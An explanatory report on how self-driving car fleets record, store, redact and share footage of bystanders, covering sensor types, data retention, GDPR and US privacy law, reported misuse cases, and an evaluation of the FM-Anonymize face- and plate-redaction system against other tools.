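# Self-driving cars and bystanders' personal data: redaction, retention and fleet surveillance

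## What self-driving cars record and where the recordings go

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and choose a path without a person at the controls. The software relies on cameras and other sensors on the outside of the car, which record whatever comes within range. On a city street, that includes bystanders such as pedestrians, cyclists, residents on their doorsteps and people in other cars, none of whom has agreed to be recorded. Companies keep some of these recordings to improve and test the software and to investigate collisions. Developers, regulators, police forces and privacy advocates disagree about how much a company should keep, in what form, and who may look at it.

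### Which vehicles do the recording

Robotaxis carry paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American service. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that the company had recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet (a group of vehicles whose recordings one company controls). In June, the US road-safety regulator had listed 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems, not counting any newer ones (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix and 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. By 24 November its cars were driving 6 million driverless miles a week, up from about 3.9 million in the second quarter, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*. Spread evenly over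 the recalled cars, that is roughly 190 miles a day each, nearly all in a handful of cities, so the same streets come into view repeatedly.

Tesla's robotaxi service is far smaller. It had covered 380,000 miles without a human supervisor by mid-2026, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. In July a Wells Fargo analyst, quoted in The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, was still asking why the number of cars was "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds".

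Other cars are driven by people to gather training data. Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* describes ordinary vehicles, owned and driven by outside operators, with outward-facing cameras and sometimes lidar and radar. Uber passes the recordings to partner companies that are developing self-driving software, but doesn't give the number of cars. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes marked cars that Tesla runs itself for the same purpose. Human-driven cars were also Waymo's main source of data for years, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company now gets far more mileage from its driverless taxi service.

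Private cars with driver assistance are by far the largest group. The owner drives, or supervises while software drives, and remains responsible. Tesla told investors in mid-2026 that it had delivered 9.7 million cars to date, including some no longer on the road, and had 1.48 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving software. Hawkins (2026) reported that cars using the supervised version of that software had passed 10 billion miles, more than thirty times Waymo's driverless total. Mileage is a poor guide to how many bystanders end up in a company's files, because a Waymo car and a privately owned Tesla may film the same pedestrian and send very different amounts of the footage to the two companies.

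### What each sensor reveals about a person

Waymo says its Jaguar I-PACE cars have 29 cameras, which together cover the full circle around the car. If a woman steps off the kerb at a San Francisco crossing as one approaches, its cameras reveal more about her than its other sensors do: her face, her clothes, what she is carrying and who is walking beside her. They also record the licence plates of cars waiting at the lights. Waymo (2020) claimed that the long-range cameras could detect pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. The footage could identify her only at a shorter range, because recognising a face takes far more pixels than detecting a person.

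The number of cameras on a car is a bad measure of bystanders' exposure, because fewer cameras with better sensors may capture a clearer picture of any one passer-by. Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). The company could use fewer than half as many cameras as before because each now has a 17-megapixel sensor. Waymo (2026), announcing the system's first driverless trips, described the sensor as sharper than other automotive cameras and better in low light.

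Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser light. A unit fires a pulse and times how long the reflection takes to return. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a pulse that bounces off a person 30 metres away returns after about 0.2 millionths of a second. Multiplying the delay by the speed of light and halving the result for the round trip gives the distance. The unit also records the direction of each pulse, so every reflection becomes a point in three-dimensional space, and millions of pulses produce a point cloud. A pedestrian appears in it without colour or a readable face, but it shows their height, build and posture, and successive sweeps also capture how they walk.

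Uber maintains that its lidar and radar data cannot identify anyone. That is easier to accept for a single sweep than for a sequence. 3DSkelMo, a 2025 collection that Waymo lists among the outside contributions to its public dataset, contains the three-dimensional skeletal motion of people, which University of Glasgow researchers derived from Waymo's recordings. It shows that street recordings hold enough detail to reconstruct how a person moves, which is the information gait recognition uses. Waymo's recordings pair lidar with camera images, however, so the work does not show what lidar could do alone, and linking the motion to a name would take further steps.

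Radar reveals the least about bystanders. It uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, speed and approximate size, even in fog and heavy rain, so it registers a pedestrian as a slow-moving object of a certain size. The outside microphones are meant to detect sirens. The August version of Waymo's privacy policy (Waymo, 2026) commits the company to safeguards "designed to limit" the collection of human voices, but does not promise to exclude them. Not every company uses all of these sensors. Tesla's head of AI argues that cameras alone are enough for safe driving.

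Combining data from the sensors can also show where and when a car recorded the woman. A Waymo car works out its exact position by matching sensor readings against a detailed map, and its lidar measures how far away she is. Together, these place her on the map, and the recording's clock adds the time. Uber's data-gathering cars also attach location and time to what they film. An image of her face at a particular clinic door at ten past eight on a Tuesday reveals much more about her than an image of her face alone.

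### From the live image to the archive

The first use of all this lasts moments. The on-board computer fuses the camera, lidar and radar readings, classifies the woman as a pedestrian, predicts several paths she might take and plans the car's own path around them. For this it needs her position, her speed, her direction and perhaps some cue to what she is about to do. It needs a few seconds of history as well, because a single frame cannot show whether she is walking or standing still. Nothing in the driving task requires the car to know who she is, or to hold on to her image once she has reached the far pavement. (Whether the software drives better if it learns from real faces is a separate question, and a contested one.)

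Recordings are also stored for purposes other than driving the car. Waymo's policy says the company uses what its cameras and microphones collect for purposes that include mapping local roads, testing, and improving its vehicles. For people in Europe, it acknowledges that the data may include faces and licence plates. An older Waymo help page assured riders that the company had not designed its systems to identify individual people from the outside cameras, but the stored images still contain identifying details, whatever use the company intends.

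The drive's log is the step between the live image and the archive. It continuously records what the sensors measured and what the software decided. Companies differ in where they search the logs for scenes worth keeping. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to go through logs and flag scenes where the car drove badly or something unusual happened, and reports from riders and local people add more. Waymo says this evaluation runs in the cloud, which implies that logs, or large parts of them, leave the car before any software has selected which moments to keep.

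Tesla filters recordings earlier, before they leave the car. According to its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the car by default processes outside camera images without sending them anywhere, and only two kinds of recording are eligible to leave it. Safety Event clips last up to 30 seconds and are triggered by a collision, an airbag deployment or something equally serious. Fleet Learning clips help to train the software. In private cars, the owner must first consent to sharing Fleet Learning clips, according to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*. Bystanders have no part in that consent. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* puts the size of a clip at several megabytes, whereas the car may generate diagnostic and driving data continuously.

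*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends triggering recordings on events such as emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters, so that a company captures near misses and the decisions human drivers make in them. The car's software can also run in "shadow" while a person drives, computing what it would have done but not touching the controls. With triggers like these, the woman's chances of entering the archive depend on how she crosses. If she walks over on a green signal while the car waits, her image will probably be of no interest. If she stumbles or runs out from behind a van, and the car brakes hard, the recording is the sort engineers want. The triggers therefore favour people at awkward or dangerous moments, which many of them would least like a company to keep. Uber's data-gathering cars don't select moments this way when recording, because Uber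 sends them out to film ordinary traffic.

Once a clip has reached the company, it needs labels that identify its contents for a learning system. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on producing training data for driving software, describes one method, which starts with recorded drives, aligns the different sensor streams in time, cleans them and cuts them into segments. One automatic process then labels the contents of each scene in bulk, while another pairs the driver's decisions with the factors behind them, such as slowing because a pedestrian was entering the crossing. People check the output of both and settle the complex or ambiguous cases. This may well be the first time a person looks closely at the picture of the woman at the crossing.

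Waymo's first public dataset (2019) contained 12 million three-dimensional labels and 1.2 million labels on camera images, marking vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Much of the labelling is now automatic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle of extracting relevant data, labelling it automatically, retraining the models and then checking them in simulation. The company runs this cycle on "exabytes" of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes).

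Waymo can rebuild a real street scene in simulation with different weather or at another time of day, and its software can generate new camera and lidar data from a compact description of the road and the objects on it. That version can keep the pedestrian's path across the road without keeping her face or coat. Waymo also generates better manoeuvres for the car from flagged events and trains on those manoeuvres. One crossing may therefore leave behind the original clip, its labels, a simulated scene and a model trained on all of them. Deleting the clip does not by itself remove the others.

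### Redacted, pseudonymised and anonymised footage

Three terms describe what a company can do to make such material less revealing, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

Redaction removes the identifying parts of an image, such as a face, a plate or a car window, by blurring, filling or replacing them. Waymo, for example, blurs faces and licence plates in the image dataset it publishes for researchers, but a pedestrian's clothes and build are still visible, as is the street corner.

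Pseudonymised data no longer carry direct identifiers, but someone with further information can link them back to a person. For example, a file with no images or names might show that "pedestrian 212" leaves the same front door at 7.40 each weekday and walks to the same bus stop. Anyone who knows who lives there could identify the pedestrian.

Data are anonymised when no one can reasonably identify a person from them, which is a stricter standard than redaction. Waymo's policy uses nearly the same wording when it reserves the right to share aggregated or anonymised information that "cannot reasonably be used to identify you". A monthly count of pedestrians at a busy crossing would meet the standard, but a blurred video of one of them might not. Much of the argument over bystanders' privacy is about this difference between redacted and anonymised data.

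Companies that favour keeping footage unredacted argue that driving software learns best from images of people as they really look, and they rely on contracts, access limits and internal rules to prevent misuse. Advocates of on-vehicle redaction want the car's computer to cover faces and licence plates before anyone uploads the footage or stores it for long. Those who treat the footage as evidence want the original preserved, because it may show who caused a crash or committed a crime. Others want to limit collection itself, arguing that a fleet can record where people go, whatever the company intends to do with the images.

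## Keeping unredacted footage under company rules

Uber says it does not blur faces in the footage it shares for training. It argues that software has to learn from natural faces to recognise them on the street, and that a face can show what a pedestrian is about to do. Human drivers use eye contact or a quick turn of the head to judge whether someone will cross. Uber believes a model trained on blurred faces would miss those clues and predict people's movements less accurately.

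Suppose a developer has thousands of clips of people standing at kerbs, each paired with what the person did next. During training, the model predicts "cross" or "wait" for each clip and is corrected when it is wrong. If people who have looked at an approaching car tend to wait for it, the model can learn that pattern, but only from images that show where people are looking. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres a second, so a correct prediction half a second earlier gives it nearly 7 more metres to slow down.

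Uber gives no figure for the improvement, though researchers elsewhere have measured how blurring affects driving software. Even a large improvement would only be a reason to show faces to a model in training. It would not explain why a partner company's staff need to see them, or why licence plates should stay legible. Uber acknowledges that its cameras may capture plates and accepts requests to remove them, but its argument covers only faces, and the characters on a plate do not help predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

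### The rules that stand in for blurring

Instead of blurring recordings, Uber relies on security measures and contracts. It encrypts recordings in transit and in storage, limits which employees can open them, trains its staff in privacy and promises to delete recordings it no longer needs. Encryption protects footage from someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer, but not from an employee with valid credentials. Protection against insiders therefore depends on how many people have access and whether anyone checks how they use it. Labelling and reviewing street scenes can require many people.

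Uber shares the recordings with selected developers, who must agree by contract to use them only for their own self-driving research and development and not to identify or profile anyone in the footage. Uber's notice does not name these partners, although it invites people to write and ask about them, and it describes no inspections or penalties for breaking the contract. If a partner ran face recognition on the recordings, a pedestrian who appeared in them would probably never find out. Because pedestrians are not parties to the contract, it would be up to Uber to enforce the ban.

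Uber stores footage from the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland on servers in those places, but it may let people in other countries, including the United States, open the footage to process it or to share it with partners.

Waymo gives bystanders less explanation, with a privacy policy (25 August 2026) that neither explains why the company needs faces nor mentions blurring. In the section for people in Europe, Waymo acknowledges that it may record faces and plates, calls them "limited personal data relating to public individuals" and says that it does not make them public. Its legal basis for mapping, testing and improving its cars is what European law calls a legitimate interest.

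### Legitimate interests and the balancing test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. The UK kept a very similar law when it left the EU. Consent is the best-known ground, but a car cannot ask everyone on a pavement. Article 6(1)(f) also allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the company or someone else, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned override them. The article gives particular weight to the interests of children.

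Courts and regulators apply this in three steps. The company must have a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people affected must not outweigh it. If the woman at the crossing were in London, Waymo would cite accurate maps, testing, research that benefits the public and better products as its interests. A regulator would probably accept those. Necessity is harder to show, because Waymo would have to explain why less intrusive data would not be enough. If a model trained on blurred faces drove just as well, Waymo would struggle to justify keeping footage of her unblurred face. Uber's engineering claim about eye contact is therefore also a legal argument about necessity.

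The weighing step, or balancing test, takes account of what a bystander could reasonably expect, how sensitive the recording is, what might happen to her as a result and what the company does to reduce the risk. She may well expect a passing car to have cameras, but she is less likely to expect a company to keep her image and train software on it. A picture of her outside a clinic should count as more sensitive than one outside a supermarket. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discussed the test in its December 2024 opinion on AI models. It listed masking personal data in a training set, or replacing it with fake data, among the measures that can reduce the effect on people. Redaction therefore counts in a company's favour, and a company that leaves faces visible has to rely on its other safeguards.

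Waymo says it has done a balancing test and will give more information about it on request. The policy does not set out the test, so readers cannot see how the company weighed, for example, a child's face or a doorway that reveals someone's religion or illness. Uber cites its own and its partners' interest in training their software, and adds that self-driving cars will ultimately serve the public. It does not mention a balancing test in its notice.

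Both companies also say that they do not use the footage to identify people. Whether they do affects how the GDPR treats the footage. The GDPR restricts biometric data much more tightly than ordinary personal data, but a photograph of a face counts as biometric only when someone processes it by technical means that can single out the person, such as face recognition.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the balancing step for a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which includes detecting and investigating crime. Waymo relies on this list in the UK when it needs personal data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime. Mapping and testing still require the balancing step. The company would therefore have to weigh the woman's interests before training on a clip of her, but not before using the same clip to investigate a theft.

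Regulators have seldom applied these rules to cars that film for development. In one case where they did, Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg in 2019 and noticed cameras attached to it. The car was recording surrounding traffic to help develop a driver-assistance system. In July 2022 the data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen has its headquarters, fined the company €1.1 million. The car had no signs telling other road users about the recording. Volkswagen also had no data-processing agreement with the firm that did the driving, had not assessed the privacy risks and had not properly documented its security measures. The commissioner did not object to the test drives themselves, because their purpose was to improve road safety. That supports the developers' view that safety research is a legitimate interest, but the fine did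 not depend on whether Volkswagen should have blurred anyone.

### What American bystanders can ask for

In the United States, a company generally needs no legal ground to film a public street or keep the recording. State privacy laws mostly give residents rights over the data afterwards. Waymo cites the laws of California, Texas and Virginia, and lists rights to see, correct and delete personal information and to opt out of its sale or use in targeted advertising. It limits deletion to "some circumstances". None of these rights allows a pedestrian to require Waymo to justify the recording or to weigh her interests against its own.

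These laws may not cover her face. California's excludes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. A company could argue that this includes a face seen in the street, and a pedestrian could reply that she did not make her face available in that sense by walking to work. Illinois has a stricter biometrics statute, which requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry and lets people sue over violations. But it does not treat a photograph as a scan, so a company that keeps the picture and runs no face recognition is not covered. Arizona had no comprehensive privacy law at the end of 2025, and Waymo has driven more miles in Phoenix than in any other city.

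The structure of Waymo's policy reflects these differences. The part for Californians gives examples of the visual and audio information Waymo may collect, including the rider's Google profile picture, video from inside the car and recordings of support calls, but doesn't mention people on the pavement. The acknowledgement about faces and plates appears only in the European part, although most of Waymo's driving takes place in America. Waymo's help page *Exercising your privacy rights* has a form for images from sensors outside the car, but only for UK residents. A pedestrian in San Francisco who has never had an account or a job with Waymo has to telephone or write to a general privacy address.

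### Asking for one's own footage

A company that promises not to identify anyone has trouble finding a person's images when they ask to see or delete them. It could search its archive for their face, but that would mean building the system it has promised not to use. Instead, it can ask where they were. Uber's form asks for as many details as possible, such as the date, time and location, and Uber may ask for a further description of the person if those are not enough. Someone who wants Uber to delete their images must therefore give it more information about themselves.

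The GDPR mostly resolves this difficulty in the company's favour. Under Article 11, a company that does not need to identify people for its own purposes need not collect extra information just to answer their requests. If it can show that it cannot tell who someone is, her rights to access and deletion lapse unless she supplies the missing details herself. This is sensible as far as it goes, because the law should not force companies to run face recognition. But it leaves the person who knows least about the recording to provide the details needed to identify her. People rarely note exactly when a car passed them, and they cannot tell whether the company kept the clip.

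Waymo says on its UK form that precision about the location, date and time is "critical" for handling a request. People who request access receive a blurred video of about 30 seconds. The blurring protects others in the scene, whose privacy the law also requires Waymo to respect. Waymo does not say whether it leaves the requester's own face clear. If it blurs her face too, she has to recognise herself by other details, such as her coat, and cannot tell how clearly the original shows her face.

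Waymo says it may verify requesters' identities, which raises a similar problem. A passport can prove a requester's name, but it cannot show that she is a particular pedestrian in the footage unless somebody compares her photograph with the recording. In Canada, Waymo promises not to keep information that people send to confirm their identity when they ask it to correct a record. It makes no such promise in the parts of its policy for Europe and the United States. Motorists should be easier to match to footage because software can look up a plate number, but that would require an index of plates, which privacy advocates would rather companies did not have.

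The process also works badly for people who are filmed often. Someone who passes a Waymo car ten times a week would have 520 encounters in a year and would need the place and time of each. If Waymo had kept all the footage and answered every request, she would receive more than four hours of blurred video in 30-second clips, and each reply could take up to 30 days. A successful deletion request would remove the clips, but not necessarily the simulated scenes and models derived from them.

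Under the GDPR, she can also object to the processing on grounds that relate to her own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. Someone hiding from a violent former partner would have a strong case. Here too, she would first have to find out that the company had filmed her.

In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because the company demanded more personal information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data. California law requires proof of identity for access and deletion requests but not for opting out, so the decision does not establish how much a company may ask of a pedestrian looking for herself in its footage. The people in the Honda case also knew the company had their data, which a pedestrian may not.

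### Whether Waymo's own files show clear faces

Waymo's UK form shows that the company blurs footage before giving it to a member of the public, but not what Waymo's employees see. That question reached the news after a burglary in San Francisco in January 2026, when a man took a Waymo taxi to a yoga studio, stole an armful of clothes and left in the same car. Cassidy's *Waymo getaway a likely S.F. first*, in the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that police obtained a search warrant in April for the account details and the car's video. The detective, Tim Faye, said Waymo no longer had the interior footage and, in the newspaper's paraphrase, "had kept the faces seen outside the car blurred for privacy reasons".

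Later accounts turned that remark into a general rule. Carscoops reported that Waymo's exterior cameras always blur faces, which would mean that the blurring happens in the car. Popular Science's *Police can’t find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo* attributed the blurring to data privacy laws. Neither account fits well with Waymo's published policy, which does not mention blurring and says that the company's data may include faces. No general American privacy law requires a company to blur the people it films in the street, either.

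Faye's account leaves three possibilities. The car itself may blur faces, in which case Waymo's archive would contain no clear exterior faces, and the policy's sentence about faces could refer to the live images that the car processes as it drives. Or Waymo may keep clear footage for a while and blur it later, which it would have had time to do in the three months between the burglary and the warrant. Or it may keep the original and blur a copy whenever it hands one over. That would match the UK form, but police with a warrant could have asked for the original, and it would be odd if they had not.

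Waymo has not said which of these is right. Its representatives declined to discuss the burglary with the Chronicle, saying only that the company tries to balance public safety and privacy, checks that police requests are legally valid and does not use facial recognition or other biometric technology to identify people. The public research dataset does not settle the question either, because Waymo could blur the images it publishes and train its own software on the originals.

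Blurring faces on the car protects bystanders much better than blurring them only on release, because a dishonest employee or a thief who gets into the archive finds no clear faces. When footage is blurred only on release, bystanders' privacy depends on the company's internal rules, even though the public sees the same blurred video either way.

### How company promises have held up

Tesla provides the most direct evidence of what employees can do with unredacted footage. In April 2023 Reuters reported, from interviews with nine former employees, that groups of Tesla staff had privately shared videos and images from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Some showed bystanders. One video showed a naked man walking up to a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. The second video spread through Tesla's office in San Mateo, California,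 in private chats.

Tesla had told customers that camera recordings would stay anonymous and would not be linked to them or their vehicles, but seven former employees told Reuters that the software they used at work could show where a recording had been made. Reuters could not obtain any of the shared images or establish how common the practice was, and some former employees said they had only seen colleagues share footage for legitimate reasons. The report also does not show that Waymo or Uber staff have behaved this way. But it does describe people misusing footage they had permission to open, which encryption does not prevent. Blurring faces before the clips reached the office would have hidden who the child was, but colleagues could still have shared the video and seen what happened.

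In December 2024, Der Spiegel reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had left location data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed in cloud storage. A whistleblower had alerted the magazine and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. For about 460,000 of the cars, the data were precise enough to reveal where the drivers lived and how they spent their days, and the magazine traced the movements of two politicians. Cariad said the data were pseudonymised and that the hackers had to bypass several protections and combine different datasets to link the data to people. It closed the gap after the club warned it.

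The exposed files held no camera footage, and the people at risk were the cars' owners and drivers, so the files are not evidence of how carefully anyone stores images of bystanders. Even so, a similar mistake with an archive of street video would expose every clear face in it, along with the times and places. Encryption in storage does not help when an intruder has working access keys. The Cariad case also shows that outsiders can sometimes identify individuals in data that a company calls pseudonymised.

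A company can also betray people's trust deliberately. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, and selling consumer reporting agencies data on their driving, which insurers used to set prices. The commission's final order, in January 2026, bars General Motors from giving such data to those agencies for five years and generally requires drivers' express consent before it collects connected-car data. The case shows how easily data collected for one purpose can be sold for another. But it concerned drivers, and the remedy does not carry over to bystanders, because a company cannot show pedestrians a consent screen.

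In April 2025 the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong published a screenshot of unreleased Waymo text about passengers' data. Gizmodo's *Waymo Considering Using In-Vehicle Cameras to Sell Ads and Train Its AI* reported that the text offered riders a way to opt out of having their personal information, including "interior camera data associated with your identity", used to train generative AI. The text also described sharing data to tailor advertisements. Waymo replied that the page contained placeholder text that did not reflect the feature's purpose, that the feature would not change its privacy policy and that it had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising.

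Waymo did not dispute that the text was real, though its reply at first looked more like a denial. It confirmed that it uses interior data to train machine-learning models, for purposes including safety and product improvement, and said the new feature would let riders opt out of that. A company spokesperson, quoted by TechSpot, said the systems "are not designed to use this data to identify individual people". Waymo's help page for riders, *Cameras inside the car*, gives the same assurance about the outside cameras.

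The policy of August 2026, sixteen months later, is consistent with the reply on advertising. In its European section, Waymo bases personalised advertising on account details, trip locations, usage data and inferences about the rider, but not on camera footage. It lists camera footage under another purpose, to "develop and promote new products and services", which goes well beyond road safety. The leaked text did not mention bystander footage, so we can learn little about it from this episode. However, the opt-out Waymo was designing depends on having an account, which a passer-by does not have.

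Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at the MIT Sloan School of Management, has warned that the purposes for collecting personal data can grow over time. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, quoted Acquisti after Waymo had disabled a car and alerted police to two teenagers inside it. Acquisti accepted that driverless taxi companies may have a duty to report danger, but saw a problem if they used such duties as a pretext for "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data for unspecified future purposes". Acquisti did not accuse Waymo of doing this. Neuman extended the point to people outside the cars.

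Company rules can also change. Uber says it may update its notice from time to time. Waymo promises not to reduce people's rights under its policy without their explicit consent, but it has no practical way to get consent from the pedestrians its cars have filmed, or to tell them about a change. Waymo also reserves the right to pass on "any and all personal information" it collects if another company buys it or merges with it. A new owner could then hold years of street footage of people who may never have heard of that company.

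## Redacting faces, plates and windows before footage leaves the car

If self-driving cars redacted faces before footage left the car, the company would never hold clear pictures of pedestrians' faces. Dishonest employees, intruders and anyone who bought the company could not get them. A court could not order the company to hand them over, and the company could not find a new use for them years later. Some people could still recognise a pedestrian by her coat, though.

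Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed software, *SVIA*, that alters street images before a car uploads them to the company's server. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) argue in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* for redacting recordings before anyone labels, shares or trains on them. They point out that a cloud service must receive the unblurred footage before it can blur it. Regulators in Europe and China also favour processing personal data inside the car, but they allow exceptions that matter to bystanders.

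Researchers who publish street images often redact them long after recording. For *BMD-45* (2026), a collection of traffic-camera images, volunteers labelled the original pictures so that the labels would be accurate for small objects and similar types of vehicle, and the researchers blurred faces and plates only before publication. In *PAVE* (2025), a collection of Chinese driving recordings, faces and plates were redacted before the data was stored or released. The paper cites China's privacy law and concludes that no raw personal information remains in the collection, though no automatic detector can guarantee that.

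### Finding faces and plates

Software must find a face before it can cover it, so most of the work is detection. Buettner and colleagues at Munich University of Applied Sciences built FM-Anonymize, a system that processes each camera image in stages. It combines existing pretrained general-purpose models, so it needs no additional training on street scenes.

FM-Anonymize starts with SAM 3, a model that outlines everything in an image matching a short text prompt. It prompts SAM 3 for people, faces and seventeen things that may carry a plate, including cars, trams, mopeds, tractors and bike racks. SAM 3 resizes every image to 1,008 pixels square, so a frame 2,200 pixels wide loses more than half its horizontal detail. To detect small objects, FM-Anonymize also runs the model on two overlapping square parts of the frame and merges duplicate detections.

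Next, it crops each vehicle more than 60 pixels wide, enlarges the crop and searches it again for plates and for people inside. In Buettner and colleagues' own recordings, from a car and from a small vehicle in a cycle lane, this second search raised the share of plates covered from 81.5% to 93.4%. It made almost no difference on a lower-resolution public test set, probably because enlarging an image cannot add detail that the camera didn't capture.

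FM-Anonymize then works out which way each person is facing. It uses another model, SAM 3D Body, to fit a three-dimensional figure to the person, then measures the angle between the direction of the face and the line from the head to the camera. An angle of 0 degrees means a full face, 90 degrees a profile and 180 degrees the back of the head. Below 130 degrees, the software covers the head from hair to chin. Above that, it leaves the head visible, because no facial features show and the context helps the people who label the footage. If the fitting fails, or the person is less than 60 pixels tall, it covers the top quarter of the person's outline.

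The software also leaves faces narrower than 8 pixels uncovered. It estimates a face's width in pixels as *f* × *w* / *z*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *w* is an assumed face width of 16 centimetres and *z* is the distance to the head. With an assumed focal length of 1,500 pixels, a face is 8 pixels wide at 30 metres, so the software would leave all faces beyond that distance uncovered. A sensor with smaller pixels behind the same lens has a longer focal length in pixels, so the software would cover faces farther away.

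Buettner and colleagues consider such faces too small to identify. Even in a face 20 pixels wide, the pupils are less than 8 pixels apart, and in the research they cite, people recognised strangers no better than chance when the pupils were 10 pixels apart. They concede that acquaintances or recognition software might still identify someone from a face this small.

The last stage looks for anything the others missed. Its most useful check is the separate search for faces, which catches people who are mostly hidden. Without this search, missed faces on the public test set rose from 80 to 601.

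### Blur, white fill and painted heads

FM-Anonymize blurs faces and fills plates with solid white. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The spread of the blur is 0.3 times the longer side of the blurred region, so a head 40 pixels tall gets a spread of 12 pixels and becomes a smudge of skin and hair colour.

A blurred plate is easier to recover than a blurred face because it has only a few characters, in a known typeface and known positions. Blurring can leave a faint trace of each character. Software can blur all 36 letters and digits and check which best matches the smudge in each position. A seven-character plate takes 7 × 36 = 252 comparisons if the blur is light enough that neighbouring characters hardly run together, whereas guessing the whole plate at once could take 78 billion. Video makes recovery easier because each frame captures the plate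 at a slightly different position, and software can combine the frames. Buettner and colleagues chose white fill because it leaves nothing for such a method to recover.

A white patch would hide a face more securely than blurring, but it would remove cues to head direction that labellers and driving software may need. Blurring keeps a little of that information. Buettner and colleagues did not test whether software trained to reverse blurring could restore the faces.

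They also offer generative replacement, which paints an artificial head over the real one. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, starts from the blurred head and never receives the original features. To keep the pose, the software gives it the positions of the eyes, nose, ears and shoulders, along with a depth picture of a generic head turned the same way. The software uses a generic head because a model of the person's own head could pass on the shape of their face. If the same pedestrian appears in several frames, the software reuses one invented reference face, which makes the face less likely to change between frames. Heads less than 24 pixels across stay blurred.

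On the public test set, the apparent direction of a painted head differed from the original by 4.4 degrees, compared with 9.9 degrees for a blurred head. This smaller error is the main reason to prefer painting for driving data, regardless of its effect on the finished software.

### Car windows and home windows

People inside other cars are bystanders too, and glass makes them hard to detect. FM-Anonymize searches enlarged images of vehicles for occupants and blurs their heads. Where reflections might hide someone from the software but not from a human viewer, it blurs the window. On the researchers' own recordings, this protected ten more of the 349 labelled faces. The software still misses faces in mirrors if they are too small.

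Lettering on a vehicle can reveal as much as its plate. A plumber's van, for example, may show a name and telephone number. Buettner and colleagues found that adding the prompt "text" picks out company names on vans, but they did not include it in the tested system. Their prompts are based on German traffic, where a bike rack repeats the plate of the car carrying it, so other countries would need their own list of prompts.

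FM-Anonymize has no step for the windows of homes. It would probably blur a resident standing close behind the glass if SAM 3 recognised a person there, but viewers could still see the room's furniture and photographs and tell whether anybody was in. A prompt for house windows would be easy to write but much harder to get right, because a street may contain hundreds of windows and most show only sky. Google blurred homes on request, and about 244,000 households in Germany asked it to do so before Street View opened there in 2010. A driverless taxi company could not easily copy that approach, because its cars film the same homes every day and residents cannot see the footage.

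Liu and colleagues go much further and replace whole buildings. They trained a model to identify the city where a street picture was taken, and it was right 99.2% of the time, relying mainly on roads and buildings. Their software therefore replaces people, vehicles, traffic signs, roads and buildings with invented versions. It adds random noise to each region, fills it using an image generator, and smooths the joins. This protects a home as well as the person in front of it. It also removes much of what a driving system has to learn from, and a developer might reasonably refuse to train a car on invented road signs.

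### How many faces and plates the software covers

Privacy recall is the share of real faces or plates that a redaction system covers. Buettner and colleagues count a face or plate as covered if the system redacts at least 80% of the box that a human labeller drew around it, so a half-redacted face counts as a miss.

Their main test used PP4AV, a public set of 3,203 road images with 3,597 labelled faces and 7,787 labelled plates. Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2023) assembled it from daytime and night-time scenes in six European cities, and reported in *PP4AV* that the best general-purpose detectors of the time did poorly on it. FM-Anonymize protected 3,517 of the faces (97.8%) and 7,436 of the plates (95.5%). The FM-Anonymize researchers had set its thresholds on their own recordings, so PP4AV was a fair test of how it handled unfamiliar images.

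Four freely available tools were run on the same images. Deface blurs only faces. EgoBlur was developed for recordings from Aria, a camera worn as glasses. UrbanAnonymizer is a detector for street images, and the fourth tool comes from Autoware, an open-source self-driving project. A false detection is a blurred patch with no labelled face or plate beneath it.

| Tool | Faces protected | False face detections | Plates protected | False plate detections |
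|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.8% | 6,439 | 95.5% | 7,333 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 82.1% | 46,097 | 87.9% | 1,028 |
| Deface | 15.9% | 5,040 | none attempted | none attempted |
| EgoBlur, more sensitive setting | 3.8% | 1,554 | 34.1% | 324 |
| EgoBlur, default setting | 1.7% | 110 | 13.0% | 16 |
| Autoware tool | 2.7% | 501 | 34.5% | 1,079 |

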